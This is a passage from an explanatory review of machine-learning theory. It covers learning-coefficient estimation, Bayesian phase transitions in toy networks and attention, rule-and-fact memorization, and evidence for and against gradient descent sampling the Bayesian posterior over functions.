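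Exact values exist for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks among them. Deep linear networks have several layers but no nonlinear units. For other networks, researchers estimate λ by perturbing the trained weights w* and measuring how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues use the formula

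λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby - loss at w*)

The average is over weights drawn from a posterior confined to the neighborhood of w* and flattened by dividing the log-likelihood by log n. If the loss around w* is an ordinary quadratic bowl, each of the d parameters contributes exactly 1/2 to the estimate, which gives the classical d/2. With 10,000 examples, n / log n is about 1,086, so an average loss increase of 0.05 gives an estimate of about 54.

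Lau and colleagues sampled the nearby weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes small gradient steps, adds random noise to each one and pulls the weights back toward w*. In deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, the estimates agreed well with the theoretical values. They then applied the method to ResNet18 on CIFAR10, where nobody knows the true coefficient, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy.

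Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that existing proofs of SGLD's convergence rely on assumptions that are false for deep linear networks and probably for other networks with flat directions. In their tests on deep linear networks, plain SGLD gave accurate averages only at step sizes where many runs diverged numerically. It also underestimated λ at the flattest solutions. In a small language model, it could return plausible but inaccurate numbers with no obvious warning sign. A variant that rescales each weight's step was the most reliable of the five samplers they tested, and it failed conspicuously when the step size was too large. Choosing the settings still takes judgment. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings whose loss traces spike or fail to level off, and leaves how best to tune them to future research.

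### Two worked cases

Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but one has a coefficient 50 higher. The nL terms cancel, and the free energies differ by 50 log n. The odds in favor of the simpler solution are therefore n^50, or 10^100 at 100 examples and 10^200 at 10,000. The constants that the formula omits could favor the complex solution when n is small, but they don't grow with n, so the posterior eventually favors the simpler one.

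Now suppose the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower. Its accuracy advantage is 0.01n, and its complexity penalty is 50 log n.

| Examples (n) | Accuracy advantage of the complex solution | Complexity disadvantage | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | simple, by 335 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | simple, by 361 |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | about even |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | complex, by 424 |

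The complex solution becomes more probable than the simple one near n = 54,500. The switch is abrupt relative to the size of the dataset. As n grows by about 1,500, the odds go from 1,000 to 1 against the complex solution to 1,000 to 1 in its favor. Researchers call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition. The constants can move the switch considerably. If they added 50 to the complex solution's free energy, it would occur near n = 60,000.

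The same formula can predict a shift toward generalizing or toward memorizing, depending on which solution has the lower loss and which has the lower coefficient. Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiments show what resembles the shift toward memorizing, with the memorizing predictor as the complex solution. The 128-input example shifts toward generalizing, because each new label adds log 2 (about 0.69) to the free energy of the memorizing functions as a group and nothing to that of the rule. Memorization therefore acts like a solution with a higher loss per example.

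Applying the formula to a real network requires both the loss and the coefficient. Researchers have estimated coefficients in networks trained on arithmetic and in transformers trained on regression, but they can calculate them exactly for competing solutions in only a few settings.

### Polygons in a toy model

Chen and colleagues found a network for which the calculation is possible. It receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them into two hidden units, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. The weights assign each input an arrow in a plane. Chen and colleagues proved that certain arrangements of these arrows into regular polygons are critical points, where the loss has zero slope.

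| Solution | Treatment of the six inputs | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | represents five, outputs zero for the sixth | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | represents five, outputs a constant 1/12 for the sixth | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | represents all six | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The 6-gon's coefficient is 1.5 higher than the 5-gon's because each fixed number adds 0.5, and the 6-gon fixes three numbers that are free in the 5-gon: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and a bias.

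According to the formula, the 6-gon overtakes the 5-gon when 0.02055n equals 1.5 log n plus a constant. Chen and colleagues estimated this constant at 2.75 from the prior, which penalizes the 6-gon's larger weights. This puts the switch at n = 601, compared with about 445 without the constant. They then sampled the posterior for ten random datasets at each size and sorted the samples by polygon. The samples shifted from 5-gons to 6-gons between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that the formula can work at modest values of n, although it is exact only in the limit of large n. Below 400 examples, the sorting was too uncertain for a useful comparison.

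The model was trained with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a 4-gon to make them pass through several high-loss solutions, and others started from posterior samples for a much smaller dataset. The loss stayed on plateaus and then dropped suddenly, and the plateaus matched the critical points that Chen and colleagues had classified. The estimated coefficient rose at each drop. For some very flat solutions the estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient, but they still ranked the solutions correctly.

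SGD's transitions matched the posterior's less well. SGD never moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest transition in the posterior. Chen and colleagues' values give odds of roughly 1,700 to 1 in favor of the 6-gon at 1,000 examples, so a run that stayed at the 5-gon was in a region with very little posterior mass. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss, or that the jump may be unlikely at each step.

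SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. Based on the same values, the posterior would make that switch near 1,600 examples and would still favor the 5-gon by about 30 to 1 at 1,000 examples. This calculation is rough because it uses the loss on the full data distribution rather than on the particular training set. But it suggests that training can make a transition that the posterior for that amount of data doesn't favor.

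Chen and colleagues' hypothesis allows for this because it requires only that each jump in training correspond to a switch in the posterior at some n, not necessarily the actual number of training examples. They found support for the hypothesis in six of the eight kinds of jump they observed, and the other two were inconclusive. But the test is lenient because, if we ignore the constants, the formula gives a switch at some n whenever the loss falls and the coefficient rises. A stricter test would compare the order or timing of the jumps with the posterior's predictions.

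### Examples and training steps

In the free energy formula, n is the number of training examples. But many of the changes researchers want to explain happen while the training set stays fixed and only the number of training steps increases. The posterior for a fixed training set doesn't change during training, so the formula alone can't predict these changes.

When each training step uses fresh data, as in many task-mixture experiments, the number of examples seen grows in proportion to the number of steps. This is one argument for using the number of steps in place of the number of examples. But a gradient step may extract much less information from its examples than Bayes' rule would, so the step count must be converted into an effective number of examples. The conversion rate has to come from experiments or from a theory of the optimizer.

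Noise can make SGD an approximate sampler from a tempered posterior, in which exp(-nβL(w)) replaces exp(-nL(w)). The factor β is larger when the noise is weaker. Since n and β appear only as a product, reducing the noise has the same effect on this distribution as adding examples. Lowering the learning rate during training might therefore act like a growing dataset. At a constant noise level, however, more steps only bring SGD closer to the same distribution.

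Chen and colleagues rely on a weaker connection between the posterior and gradient descent. The critical points of the loss shape both, so the same solutions should appear in both. But they don't think transitions in one have to be related to transitions in the other.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses the learning coefficient to rank solutions on a fixed dataset and leaves the timing of the move between them to the optimizer's dynamics. It explicitly avoids equating sample size with training time. This separation seems necessary to explain grokking. If the memorizing and generalizing solutions both have almost zero loss and the generalizing one has the lower coefficient, then, constants aside, the posterior favors the generalizing solution throughout training. The formula might explain which solution the network reaches, but the delay in reaching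 it must come from the optimizer's dynamics. The paper describes the full theoretical connection between the posterior and SGD as still open.

### When attention starts to copy

A theory can also avoid the substitution by predicting what happens when networks train on datasets of different sizes. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) does this for attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. Language models often develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and predict whatever followed it. The paper examines only the first component of this mechanism, which copies information from the previous position.

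The network has one attention layer and has to output the previous symbol at each position in a sequence of 25 random symbols from a vocabulary of five. The calculation averages over all the weights that produce a given attention pattern, which yields a posterior over patterns instead of a comparison between regions of weights. Because of the task's symmetry, two numbers describe the relevant patterns, the strength of uniform attention to the whole sequence and the strength of attention to the previous position. The negative logarithm of this posterior plays the same role as the free energy. The prior favors weak, unstructured attention, while the data favor copying the previous symbol.

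How abruptly the posterior shifts from uniform attention to copying depends on how the network normalizes attention. Standard transformers use softmax, which makes each position's attention weights positive and sum to one. With softmax, the posterior has one peak at uniform attention and another at copying, and the copying peak becomes the higher one at about 300 training sequences, where the predicted loss drops abruptly. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the change is gradual. Uniform attention first grows continuously from zero, starting at about 23 sequences in the calculation, and copying slowly replaces it as the dataset grows to several hundred. In this task, copying is the more accurate solution and needs more data, but it is also the general rule, so the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity is not always between a complex memorizing solution and a simple generalizing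 one.

To test the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes between 1 and 800 sequences, first with Adam and then with SGLD to sample the posterior. The measured attention patterns closely followed the predictions, including the jump for softmax attention. The largest deviation was in the SGLD samples for linear attention, in the range where copying gradually takes over. The predicted boundary also held when they varied the sequence length and the vocabulary.

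These tests vary n directly, so they are more direct evidence than a comparison with training time. They are not fully independent, because each SGLD run started from the solution that Adam had found. For linear attention, some Adam runs got stuck at a higher loss, and Lavie and colleagues left them out of the reported Adam results. They selected runs by loss alone, not by whether the attention pattern matched the theory. The linear-attention results therefore show where successful runs end up, but not how often training succeeds. With softmax, every run reached the best solution.

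According to the paper, a sampler with any noise will eventually leave a poor minimum, whereas noiseless gradient descent can stay there forever. Letting the running time go to infinity and then taking the noise to zero can therefore give a different result from running for infinite time without noise. The theory also assumes very wide networks and strong regularization. It explains an abrupt change as the dataset grows. The sudden appearance of induction heads during the training of a language model may or may not have the same cause.

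### Learning a rule and its exceptions

One network can also combine the solutions compared so far, by learning a rule and storing exceptions to it. Storing an exception lowers the free energy when the reduction in total loss outweighs the added complexity. Suppose a fact appears in one training example out of 10,000, not knowing it adds 2 to the loss each time, and storing it raises λ by 5. Storing the fact then lowers the average loss by 0.0002. This outweighs the added complexity at about 317,000 examples, after the fact has appeared about 32 times, and rarer facts would need more data.

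*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a harder case, in which each fact appears only once. The inputs are random vectors. Most labels follow a rule, the sign of a weighted sum of the input's entries, but a fraction are random "facts". The learner isn't told which labels are random. Its memorization error is the share of random labels it fails to reproduce, and its generalization error is the share of new inputs it labels differently from the rule.

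For the learner, the facts are ordinary label noise. If 10% of the labels are random, half of those agree with the rule by chance, so about 5% of all labels contradict it. Harel and colleagues' theorem concerns how memorizing such noise harms predictions on new cases. Farné and colleagues instead count recall of the random labels as a success, since a useful model has to know irregular verbs as well as the regular pattern.

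They solved the model for several simple learners in the limit of many examples and many input dimensions. A learner with enough spare capacity can reproduce every fact and still learn much of the rule. How well it does both depends on the strength of regularization, the penalty on complex solutions. In kernel ridge regression, which makes the same average predictions as a Gaussian process, this strength corresponds to the amount of label noise the process assumes. If the assumed noise is close to zero, the learner reproduces every label, including the random ones. With more assumed noise, it can learn the rule better, but it reproduces fewer of the facts.

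This conflict depends on the kernel, the function the learner uses to measure how similar two inputs are. Many kernels achieve the best possible generalization error when the regularization is tuned for it, but far fewer do so while also recalling every fact. Farné and colleagues found the same trade-off for fixed kernels in a similar task built from CIFAR10 images. Deep networks that learned their own representations of the images reduced the trade-off substantially, recalling the facts while generalizing better.

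## Whether gradient descent should be expected to sample the posterior

Either the random batches or the random starting weights might make training sample from the posterior. Noise from the batches could keep the weights moving until they have visited each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Alternatively, each run could settle on a solution near its start, with the random starts spreading the runs across solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. Researchers have proved theorems for both mechanisms, but ordinary training doesn't meet their conditions.

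### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with a carefully chosen amount of added noise. As Hitchcock and Hoogland write it, each step changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2) ∇log π(w) + √ε η

where π is the posterior over weights, ε is the step size and η is fresh Gaussian noise, equally strong in every direction. The gradient pushes the weights toward more probable values while the noise spreads them out. With very small steps, the share of time the weights spend in any region approaches that region's posterior mass.

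Suppose a weight θ has a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and an average loss per example of hθ²/2, where h is the curvature of the loss. After n examples, its posterior variance is 1/(1 + nh). For n = 1,000, this is about 0.001 in a steep direction with h = 1 and about 0.091 in a flat direction with h = 0.01. Langevin dynamics reproduces both values, because it adds the same noise in both directions but the gradient pulls the weight back less strongly in the flat one.

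The prior in Langevin training comes from weight decay, and given enough time, the starting weights stop affecting the result. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives a prior variance of T/γ for a two-layer network, where γ is the strength of the weight decay and T is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. Lowering the temperature without changing the weight decay therefore also narrows the prior. The posterior P_B(f|S) takes its prior from the distribution of starting weights, so Langevin training samples it only if the weight decay is set to give the same prior.

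Even then, sampling may take far too long. To move between two minima, the weights have to cross a region of higher loss, and the waiting time typically grows exponentially with the height of this barrier. If the average loss rises by 0.1 at the barrier and there are 1,000 training examples, the log posterior falls by 100, and the waiting time includes a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose accept that Langevin dynamics samples the posterior in principle, but only with "unrealistically long mixing times", where the mixing time is how long a sampler must run before its position barely depends on where it started.

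Finite steps cause a separate problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a theorem that fixed-step Langevin dynamics diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly in the weights. They prove that the loss of a deep linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so with two layers the gradient grows cubically. For a single weight with loss w⁴/4 and a step size of 0.01, gradient descent from w = 1 moves to 0.99. From w = 15, it jumps to about -19, then 47, then -1,000. Langevin noise will eventually push the weight far enough out to diverge, although with small steps this may take longer than anyone would run the sampler.

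### The noise in ordinary SGD

SGD's noise comes from its batches, so its strength in each direction isn't set by hand. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* notes that SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if this noise were the same everywhere in weight space and equally strong in every direction. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also treats SGD as a posterior sampler. It assumes small, uniformly drawn batches and noise that changes slowly as the weights move, but these conditions alone don't make the noise equally strong in every direction.

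In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei calculate what happens when the gradient noise is unequal across directions. They assume that the weights stay near one minimum, where the loss is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian and roughly constant. With a constant learning rate, the weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. The learning rate and batch size control its spread, while its shape depends on both the noise and the curvature.

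If the noise variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature, the extra noise in steep directions cancels the stronger pull, and the weights spread equally in every direction. For the steep and flat directions above, Mandt and colleagues' formula for the best single learning rate gives a variance of about 0.002 in both. If we ignore the prior, the posterior variances are 0.001 and 0.1. SGD's variance is therefore twice the posterior's in the steep direction and a fiftieth of it in the flat one.

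Under the same assumptions, correcting each direction separately makes the samples exact. The correction multiplies each gradient by the suitably scaled inverse of the noise covariance, which gives larger steps where there is less noise. The full correction is impractical for a large network because the matrix has a row and a column for every weight. It also requires some noise in every direction. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the noise in several small image networks and found that its covariance had a rank of about 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights. Almost every direction had practically no noise, so the inverse doesn't exist unless one adds noise artificially.

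Chaudhari and Soatto also proved that the long-run distribution of SGD matches the training loss only when the noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise, SGD behaves as if it were sampling for a different loss, and the weights tend to travel in loops. They assumed that SGD settles into a unique long-run distribution and that its dynamics meet a further condition. When they trained a small network on shrunken MNIST digits for 100,000 passes through the data, they found slow periodic movements and correlations between distant points in the run, which independent jitter around a minimum would not produce.

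A more basic difficulty is that, with squared loss and no weight decay, SGD stops once the network fits every label exactly, because the gradient is then zero on every example and so on every batch. SGD stays at the first interpolating solution it reaches, so it can't move among such solutions in proportion to their posterior mass. With the usual classification loss, the gradient noise fades instead of vanishing, since that loss only approaches zero.

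*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives the long-run distribution of each learned component in a simplified case where the layers stay aligned with the target and each batch contains fresh data. Without label noise, the distribution collapses to the single value that noiseless gradient descent reaches. With label noise, it approximates a Boltzmann distribution, which has the same general form as a tempered posterior. In both cases, the network learns the components of the target in the same order as under noiseless gradient descent, and the noise mainly changes how long each step takes.

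Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, defend a more limited connection between SGD and the posterior. Late in training, the weights in their experiments moved more slowly than in ordinary diffusion, where distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. They model SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where the local learning coefficient affects how easily the weights move. In a region where this ease of movement is roughly constant, the long-run distribution they derive is a tempered posterior. They argue that this explains why trained networks resemble posterior samples, with deviations where SGD can't easily reach part of the posterior. But the derivation is local, so it doesn't determine how often runs enter one region rather than another.

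### Random starts in linear models

When noise fades or has little effect, differences between runs must come mostly from their starting weights. In linear models, random starting weights can be enough to sample the posterior exactly.

Suppose a model has two weights with independent, identical Gaussian priors, and its single training example requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. A run starts at (0.8, -0.4), where the sum is 0.4. The gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent adds 0.3 to each and stops at (1.1, -0.1). The sum is now 1, and the difference between the weights is still 1.2. In the posterior, the sum is also exactly 1, and the difference keeps its prior distribution because the example carries no information about it. Repeated runs from starts drawn from the prior therefore sample the posterior exactly, without any noise during training.

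Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani called this procedure "sample-then-optimize" in a 2017 paper for the workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. It applies to a neural network if training changes only the last layer, because the output is a linear function of that layer's weights. *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (2022) describes how training the last layer on squared error from a random start gives a sample from that layer's posterior, conditional on the other layers.

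This condition matters in a network of finite width. The earlier layers keep their random weights, so their features (the quantities they compute from the input) come from the prior, whereas the full posterior would give more weight to features that make the training labels more probable.

If the labels are noisy, plain optimization fits them too closely. Adding fresh noise to the training labels in each run and penalizing distance from the starting weights can correct this. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) reviews why regularized last-layer training can sample the posterior in this case. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) writes the same kind of sample as a draw from the prior plus a correction computed from the data.

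The equivalence fails for nonlinear models. *Randomize-Then-Optimize* (2014) uses a similar procedure to infer hidden quantities from noisy measurements. Its samples come exactly from the posterior when the model is linear, but from a different distribution when it is nonlinear. The method corrects for this by reweighting or rejecting samples, which ordinary neural network training does not do.

### Very wide networks

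Very wide networks don't avoid this problem. With a suitable scaling of the weights and squared loss, each weight barely moves during training, and the output changes almost linearly with the weights. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains why training from random starts still doesn't sample the posterior when every layer learns.

The covariance of the neural network Gaussian process, K, describes the outputs of random networks before training. The neural tangent kernel, Θ, determines how fitting one example changes the outputs for other inputs. The last layer contributes exactly K to Θ, and the earlier layers contribute the rest. Sample-then-optimize requires the starting functions to have a covariance proportional to Θ. When all the layers train, the starting functions still have covariance K, which lacks the earlier layers'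 contribution.

For example, suppose there is one training input, with label y, and one test input. Under K, each output has variance 1 and the two outputs have covariance 0.5. The corresponding entries of Θ are 2 and 1.4. The predictions for the test input are as follows.

| Distribution of the test output | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with prior K | 0.5y | 0.75 |
| Trained wide networks | 0.7y | 0.79 |
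| Posterior with prior Θ | 0.7y | 1.02 |

The trained networks have the same mean as the posterior with prior Θ but a smaller variance. They differ from the posterior with prior K in both mean and variance.

He and colleagues supply the missing randomness. For each network, they draw a second, independent set of starting weights and use it to construct a random function with the covariance contributed by the earlier layers. They add this function to the network's output and keep it fixed during training. In the limit of infinite width, the trained sum is an exact posterior sample. The method adds negligible computation, and they prove that an ensemble of such networks makes less confident predictions than a standard ensemble.

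However, this posterior has a prior with kernel Θ, whereas P_B(f|S) uses the prior of randomly drawn networks, which has kernel K in the wide limit. Standard training of all the layers therefore does not sample P_B(f|S) exactly in this limit. Training only the last layer gives the right prior, but then the network can't learn new features. The proof doesn't establish how far standard training departs from P_B(f|S) on real data, and it covers only networks whose weights barely change during training.

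### A steep direction and a flat one

Scherlis and Belrose use a quadratic loss to show that gradient descent can also distort the posterior within a single region. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise, a weight with loss hθ²/2 moves from θ₀ to θ₀ exp(-ht) in time t. If the starting weights have a variance of 1, their variance at time t is exp(-2ht), while the posterior variance stays at 1/(1 + nh).

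| Distribution | Steep direction (h = 1) | Flat direction (h = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and prior | 1 | 1 |
| Posterior after 1,000 examples | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| Gradient flow at t = 3.45 | 0.001 | 0.93 |
| Gradient flow at t = 120 | about 10^-104 | 0.091 |

No stopping time gives the right variance in both the steep and the flat direction. If training stops when the variance in the steep direction matches the posterior, the flat direction has hardly changed from its starting distribution. If training continues until the variance in the flat direction matches, all the runs have practically the same value in the steep direction. This happens because the posterior variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/h, where h is the curvature, while the variance across runs under gradient flow falls exponentially with h.

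The mismatch disappears in the linear example with two weights because the data constrain each direction either completely or not at all. The training example fixes the sum of the weights exactly, so the sum's posterior variance is zero, and its variance under gradient flow also reaches zero given unlimited time. The difference between the weights has no effect on the loss, so h is zero and both variances stay at their starting value. The mismatch arises in intermediate directions, which the data constrain only loosely. Neural networks have many such directions, and some may affect predictions on new inputs even though they barely affect the training loss.

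### Reaching different regions

Scherlis and Belrose use "strong volume hypothesis" for the claim that training samples exactly from the posterior. The quadratic example refutes this claim for gradient flow, but it doesn't show how runs divide among separate regions. Under their weaker version, the probability that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior mass of the larger neighborhood that contains it, but the weights within the region need not follow the posterior.

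The strength of this version of the claim depends on how the neighborhood is defined. If it includes every starting point from which gradient flow leads to the low-loss region, the claim is true by definition, since runs end in that region exactly as often as they start in the neighborhood. The Bayesian account needs how often runs end in a region to be related to how many weights there already fit the data, because only those weights have appreciable posterior mass. A region can be reached from many starting points without containing many weights that fit well.

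Suppose a generalizing region contains 10^-6 of the prior and a memorizing region contains 10^-9, and both fit the training data equally well. The posterior then favors the generalizing region by 1,000 to 1. But if 70% of random starts lie on slopes that lead down to the memorizing region, gradient flow will end there 70% of the time.

Scherlis and Belrose write the odds between two regions A and B as a product of two factors:

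P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

Volume means prior mass, and density means how much more often training lands on a typical point of the region than a random draw would. At the start of training, the density ratio is 1 for any pair of regions. The strong hypothesis requires it to still be 1 at the end of training for regions with the same loss. A weaker hypothesis, which they endorse, requires only that the volume ratio have a larger effect than the density ratio.

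In the example, the volume ratio is 1,000. If training reached the generalizing region 50 times as often as the memorizing one, the density ratio would be 1/20. The strong hypothesis would be false, but volume would still matter more than the optimizer's bias. If instead 70% of runs ended in the memorizing region, the density ratio would be about 1/2,300, and the modest hypothesis would be false too.

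No theorem guarantees that the density ratio stays moderate in a real network. Scherlis and Belrose also leave the choice of regions open, which matters because low-loss weights may form one connected set with no natural boundary between memorizing and generalizing solutions. They suspect that the optimizer affects the ratio. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, which may partly cancel the advantage that the architecture gives to simple functions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this as a reason such optimizers often generalize worse than SGD.

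Measuring the volume around a trained network gives only the volume factor. Scherlis and Belrose instead propose estimating the prior mass of all starting points that lead to a given trained behavior. This mass would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces that behavior, so comparing it with the volume would test the hypothesis directly.

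## Comparing trained networks with the posterior, function by function

Training the same network repeatedly and counting the outcomes is a more direct way to estimate how likely training is to produce a given behavior. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues trained a network up to a million times per experiment and compared the counts with the posterior, P_B(f|S).

### A million runs on handwritten digits

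The main experiment trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to classify MNIST digits as even or odd. Each run started from fresh random weights, trained on the same 10,000 images with SGD, and stopped after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. The researchers then recorded the network's labels for 100 other images. They counted two networks that agreed on all 100 labels as the same function, even if the networks would disagree about other images.

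This definition doesn't depend on the correct labels for the 100 images. There are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) ways to label the images, and a network of this size should be able to produce any of these labelings while still fitting the training set.

The researchers calculated the posterior from the neural network Gaussian process, without using gradient descent. With squared-error loss, a formula gives the exact distribution of the process's outputs on the 100 images, conditional on the training labels. The researchers drew a million sets of outputs from this distribution and labeled each image by the sign of its output.

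The SGD runs and the posterior samples shared 913 functions, fewer than one in 10^27 of the 2^100 possible. These functions accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. A few tens of them made up 90% of the probability in both cases, and their frequencies under SGD and the posterior were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The mean error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. By comparison, more than half of all possible functions get between 47 and 53 images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong.

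Any two accurate classifiers would show some of this agreement. If every image had the same 1.6% chance of a wrong label, independently of the others, about 20% of samples would contain no errors, whatever method produced them. SGD and the posterior also tend to get the same images wrong, which is more informative. Error rates differed between images by many orders of magnitude, and the most probable function mislabels one image, which suggests that networks got that image wrong more often than right.

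Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were close to independent. Multiplying the error rates of single images predicted fairly well how often whole functions appeared, both for SGD and for the posterior. This makes the match easier to explain, but also somewhat less impressive. If errors are independent, 100 error rates determine the probabilities of all 10^30 functions, and only a handful of hard images have rates high enough to matter. Ten ambiguous images can generate 1,024 functions, so the agreement on 913 functions amounts to far fewer than 913 separate confirmations.

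### Other data and architectures

The researchers repeated the comparison on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, film reviews from IMDb and a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. For the reviews they used an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word. The table lists the experiments with squared-error loss for which they reported the overlap. "Shared functions" are those that appeared both in training and in the posterior sample.

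| Data | Network and optimizer | Posterior probability of shared functions | Training probability of shared functions | Posterior error | Trained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected, SGD | 99.96% | 97.70% | 1.61% | 1.88% |
| IMDb reviews | LSTM, Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% | 5.04% | 5.22% |
| Ionosphere | fully connected, Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% | 5.41% | 4.59% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels randomized | fully connected, SGD | 99.3% | 24.3% | 5.80% | 13.4% |

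The low overlap for the reviews is partly due to small samples, since the researchers could produce only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior samples. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, one function accounted for more than 99% of both the training runs and the posterior samples, so the match was excellent but there were almost no other functions to compare.

Many of the remaining experiments used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. No exact formula for the posterior exists with this loss, so the researchers used the approximation that Valle-Pérez and colleagues had used for the marginal likelihood. The correlations were still strong, but the approximation tends to underestimate probabilities, so the researchers multiplied them by a constant to make them add up to one. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere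 data, and about 115,000 for the film reviews. The cross-entropy results are therefore evidence about which functions are more probable than others, but not much about their absolute frequencies.

With Adam and cross-entropy loss on MNIST, the correlation with the posterior became stronger as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, and the error fell from 6.65% to 0.89%. In a squared-error experiment with only 1,000 images, about 40% of the runs of Adagrad, another variant of SGD, produced functions that also appeared in the posterior sample.

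### Optimizers and batch sizes

The posterior depends on the architecture and the data but not on the optimizer, so it can't explain differences between optimizers. With cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, the mean error on the same 100 MNIST images ranged from 1.02% for RMSprop to 2.63% for Adagrad, with Adadelta at 1.23% and Adam at 2.20%.

Changing the batch size had about as much effect. Adam's error was 1.13% with batches of 32, 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at the largest batch size lowered the error to 2.14%, and the most common functions then appeared about as often as they had with batches of 128. With squared-error loss, networks trained with larger batches generalized better. Adam with batches of 32 also produced functions at nearly the same frequencies as RMSprop with batches of 128, which a comparison with the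 posterior alone would not have shown.

Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order. They separate why an overparameterized network generalizes at all from how to improve a network that already generalizes, and they claim that the posterior explains only the first. The results support this distinction, since all four optimizers ended up in the same tiny fraction of the 10^30 functions but differed in error by a factor of about 2.6. That difference may still be all that matters to someone building an image classifier.

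### A rival prediction from the neural tangent kernel

On MNIST, the neural tangent kernel predicted the results of SGD less well than the posterior did. This is surprising because the kernel describes infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, while the posterior contains no information about gradient descent. The functions in a sample of ten million draws from the kernel's distribution covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability, compared with 77.5% of the posterior's.

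The kernel matches SGD less closely than the posterior does function by function, even though its mean error of 1.69% is nearer to SGD's 1.88% than the posterior's 1.61% is. The kernel puts too much probability on one function that makes two errors and too little on many functions that SGD finds fairly often. Mingard and colleagues call this surprising and suspect that the infinitely small learning rate is the cause.

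According to the theory of very wide networks, standard training does not sample P_B(f|S) exactly. At a width of 1,024 and an ordinary learning rate, however, SGD's distribution over functions was closer to P_B(f|S) than to the distribution the theory gives for gradient descent, though nobody has proved that it should be.

### When the labels are noisy

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* gives a heuristic explanation for the match between trained networks and the posterior that is close to Scherlis and Belrose's weaker hypothesis, that volume matters more than the optimizer's bias. If the volumes of functions differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, the optimizer can make a function several times more or less likely with little effect on which functions are common.

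Mingard and colleagues compare this to a pattern in evolution called the arrival of the frequent. RNA molecules fold into shapes, and the shapes that evolution reaches first are mostly those that random sequences produce most often, even though evolution is far from equilibrium. The comparison suits their experiments better than Langevin dynamics does, because most of their runs stop at the first solution that fits the training data, without exploring others.

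The heuristic predicts that SGD will match the posterior less closely when the posterior is spread more evenly across functions, as happens with random labels. With 20% of the MNIST training labels randomized, SGD still found nearly all the functions that were probable under the posterior. But about three-quarters of SGD's probability lay on functions absent from the posterior sample, and its error was 13.4%, more than twice the posterior's 5.80%.

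The prediction held, but this weakens the case for applying the result to memorization. Among the table's squared-error comparisons, only the noisy-label experiment required the network to store arbitrary labels to fit the data, and it gave the worst match between the trained networks and the posterior. In that experiment, the optimizer also produced worse generalization than the posterior would have.

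### Weakening the prior on purpose

All these experiments took the prior as given. ReLU networks have a strong simplicity bias for any reasonable distribution of the random weights, so some other property of the networks, rather than this bias, might explain why they generalize well. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the 2023 preprint that introduced the 128-input comparison. It describes a way to change the bias while keeping the rest of the architecture the same.

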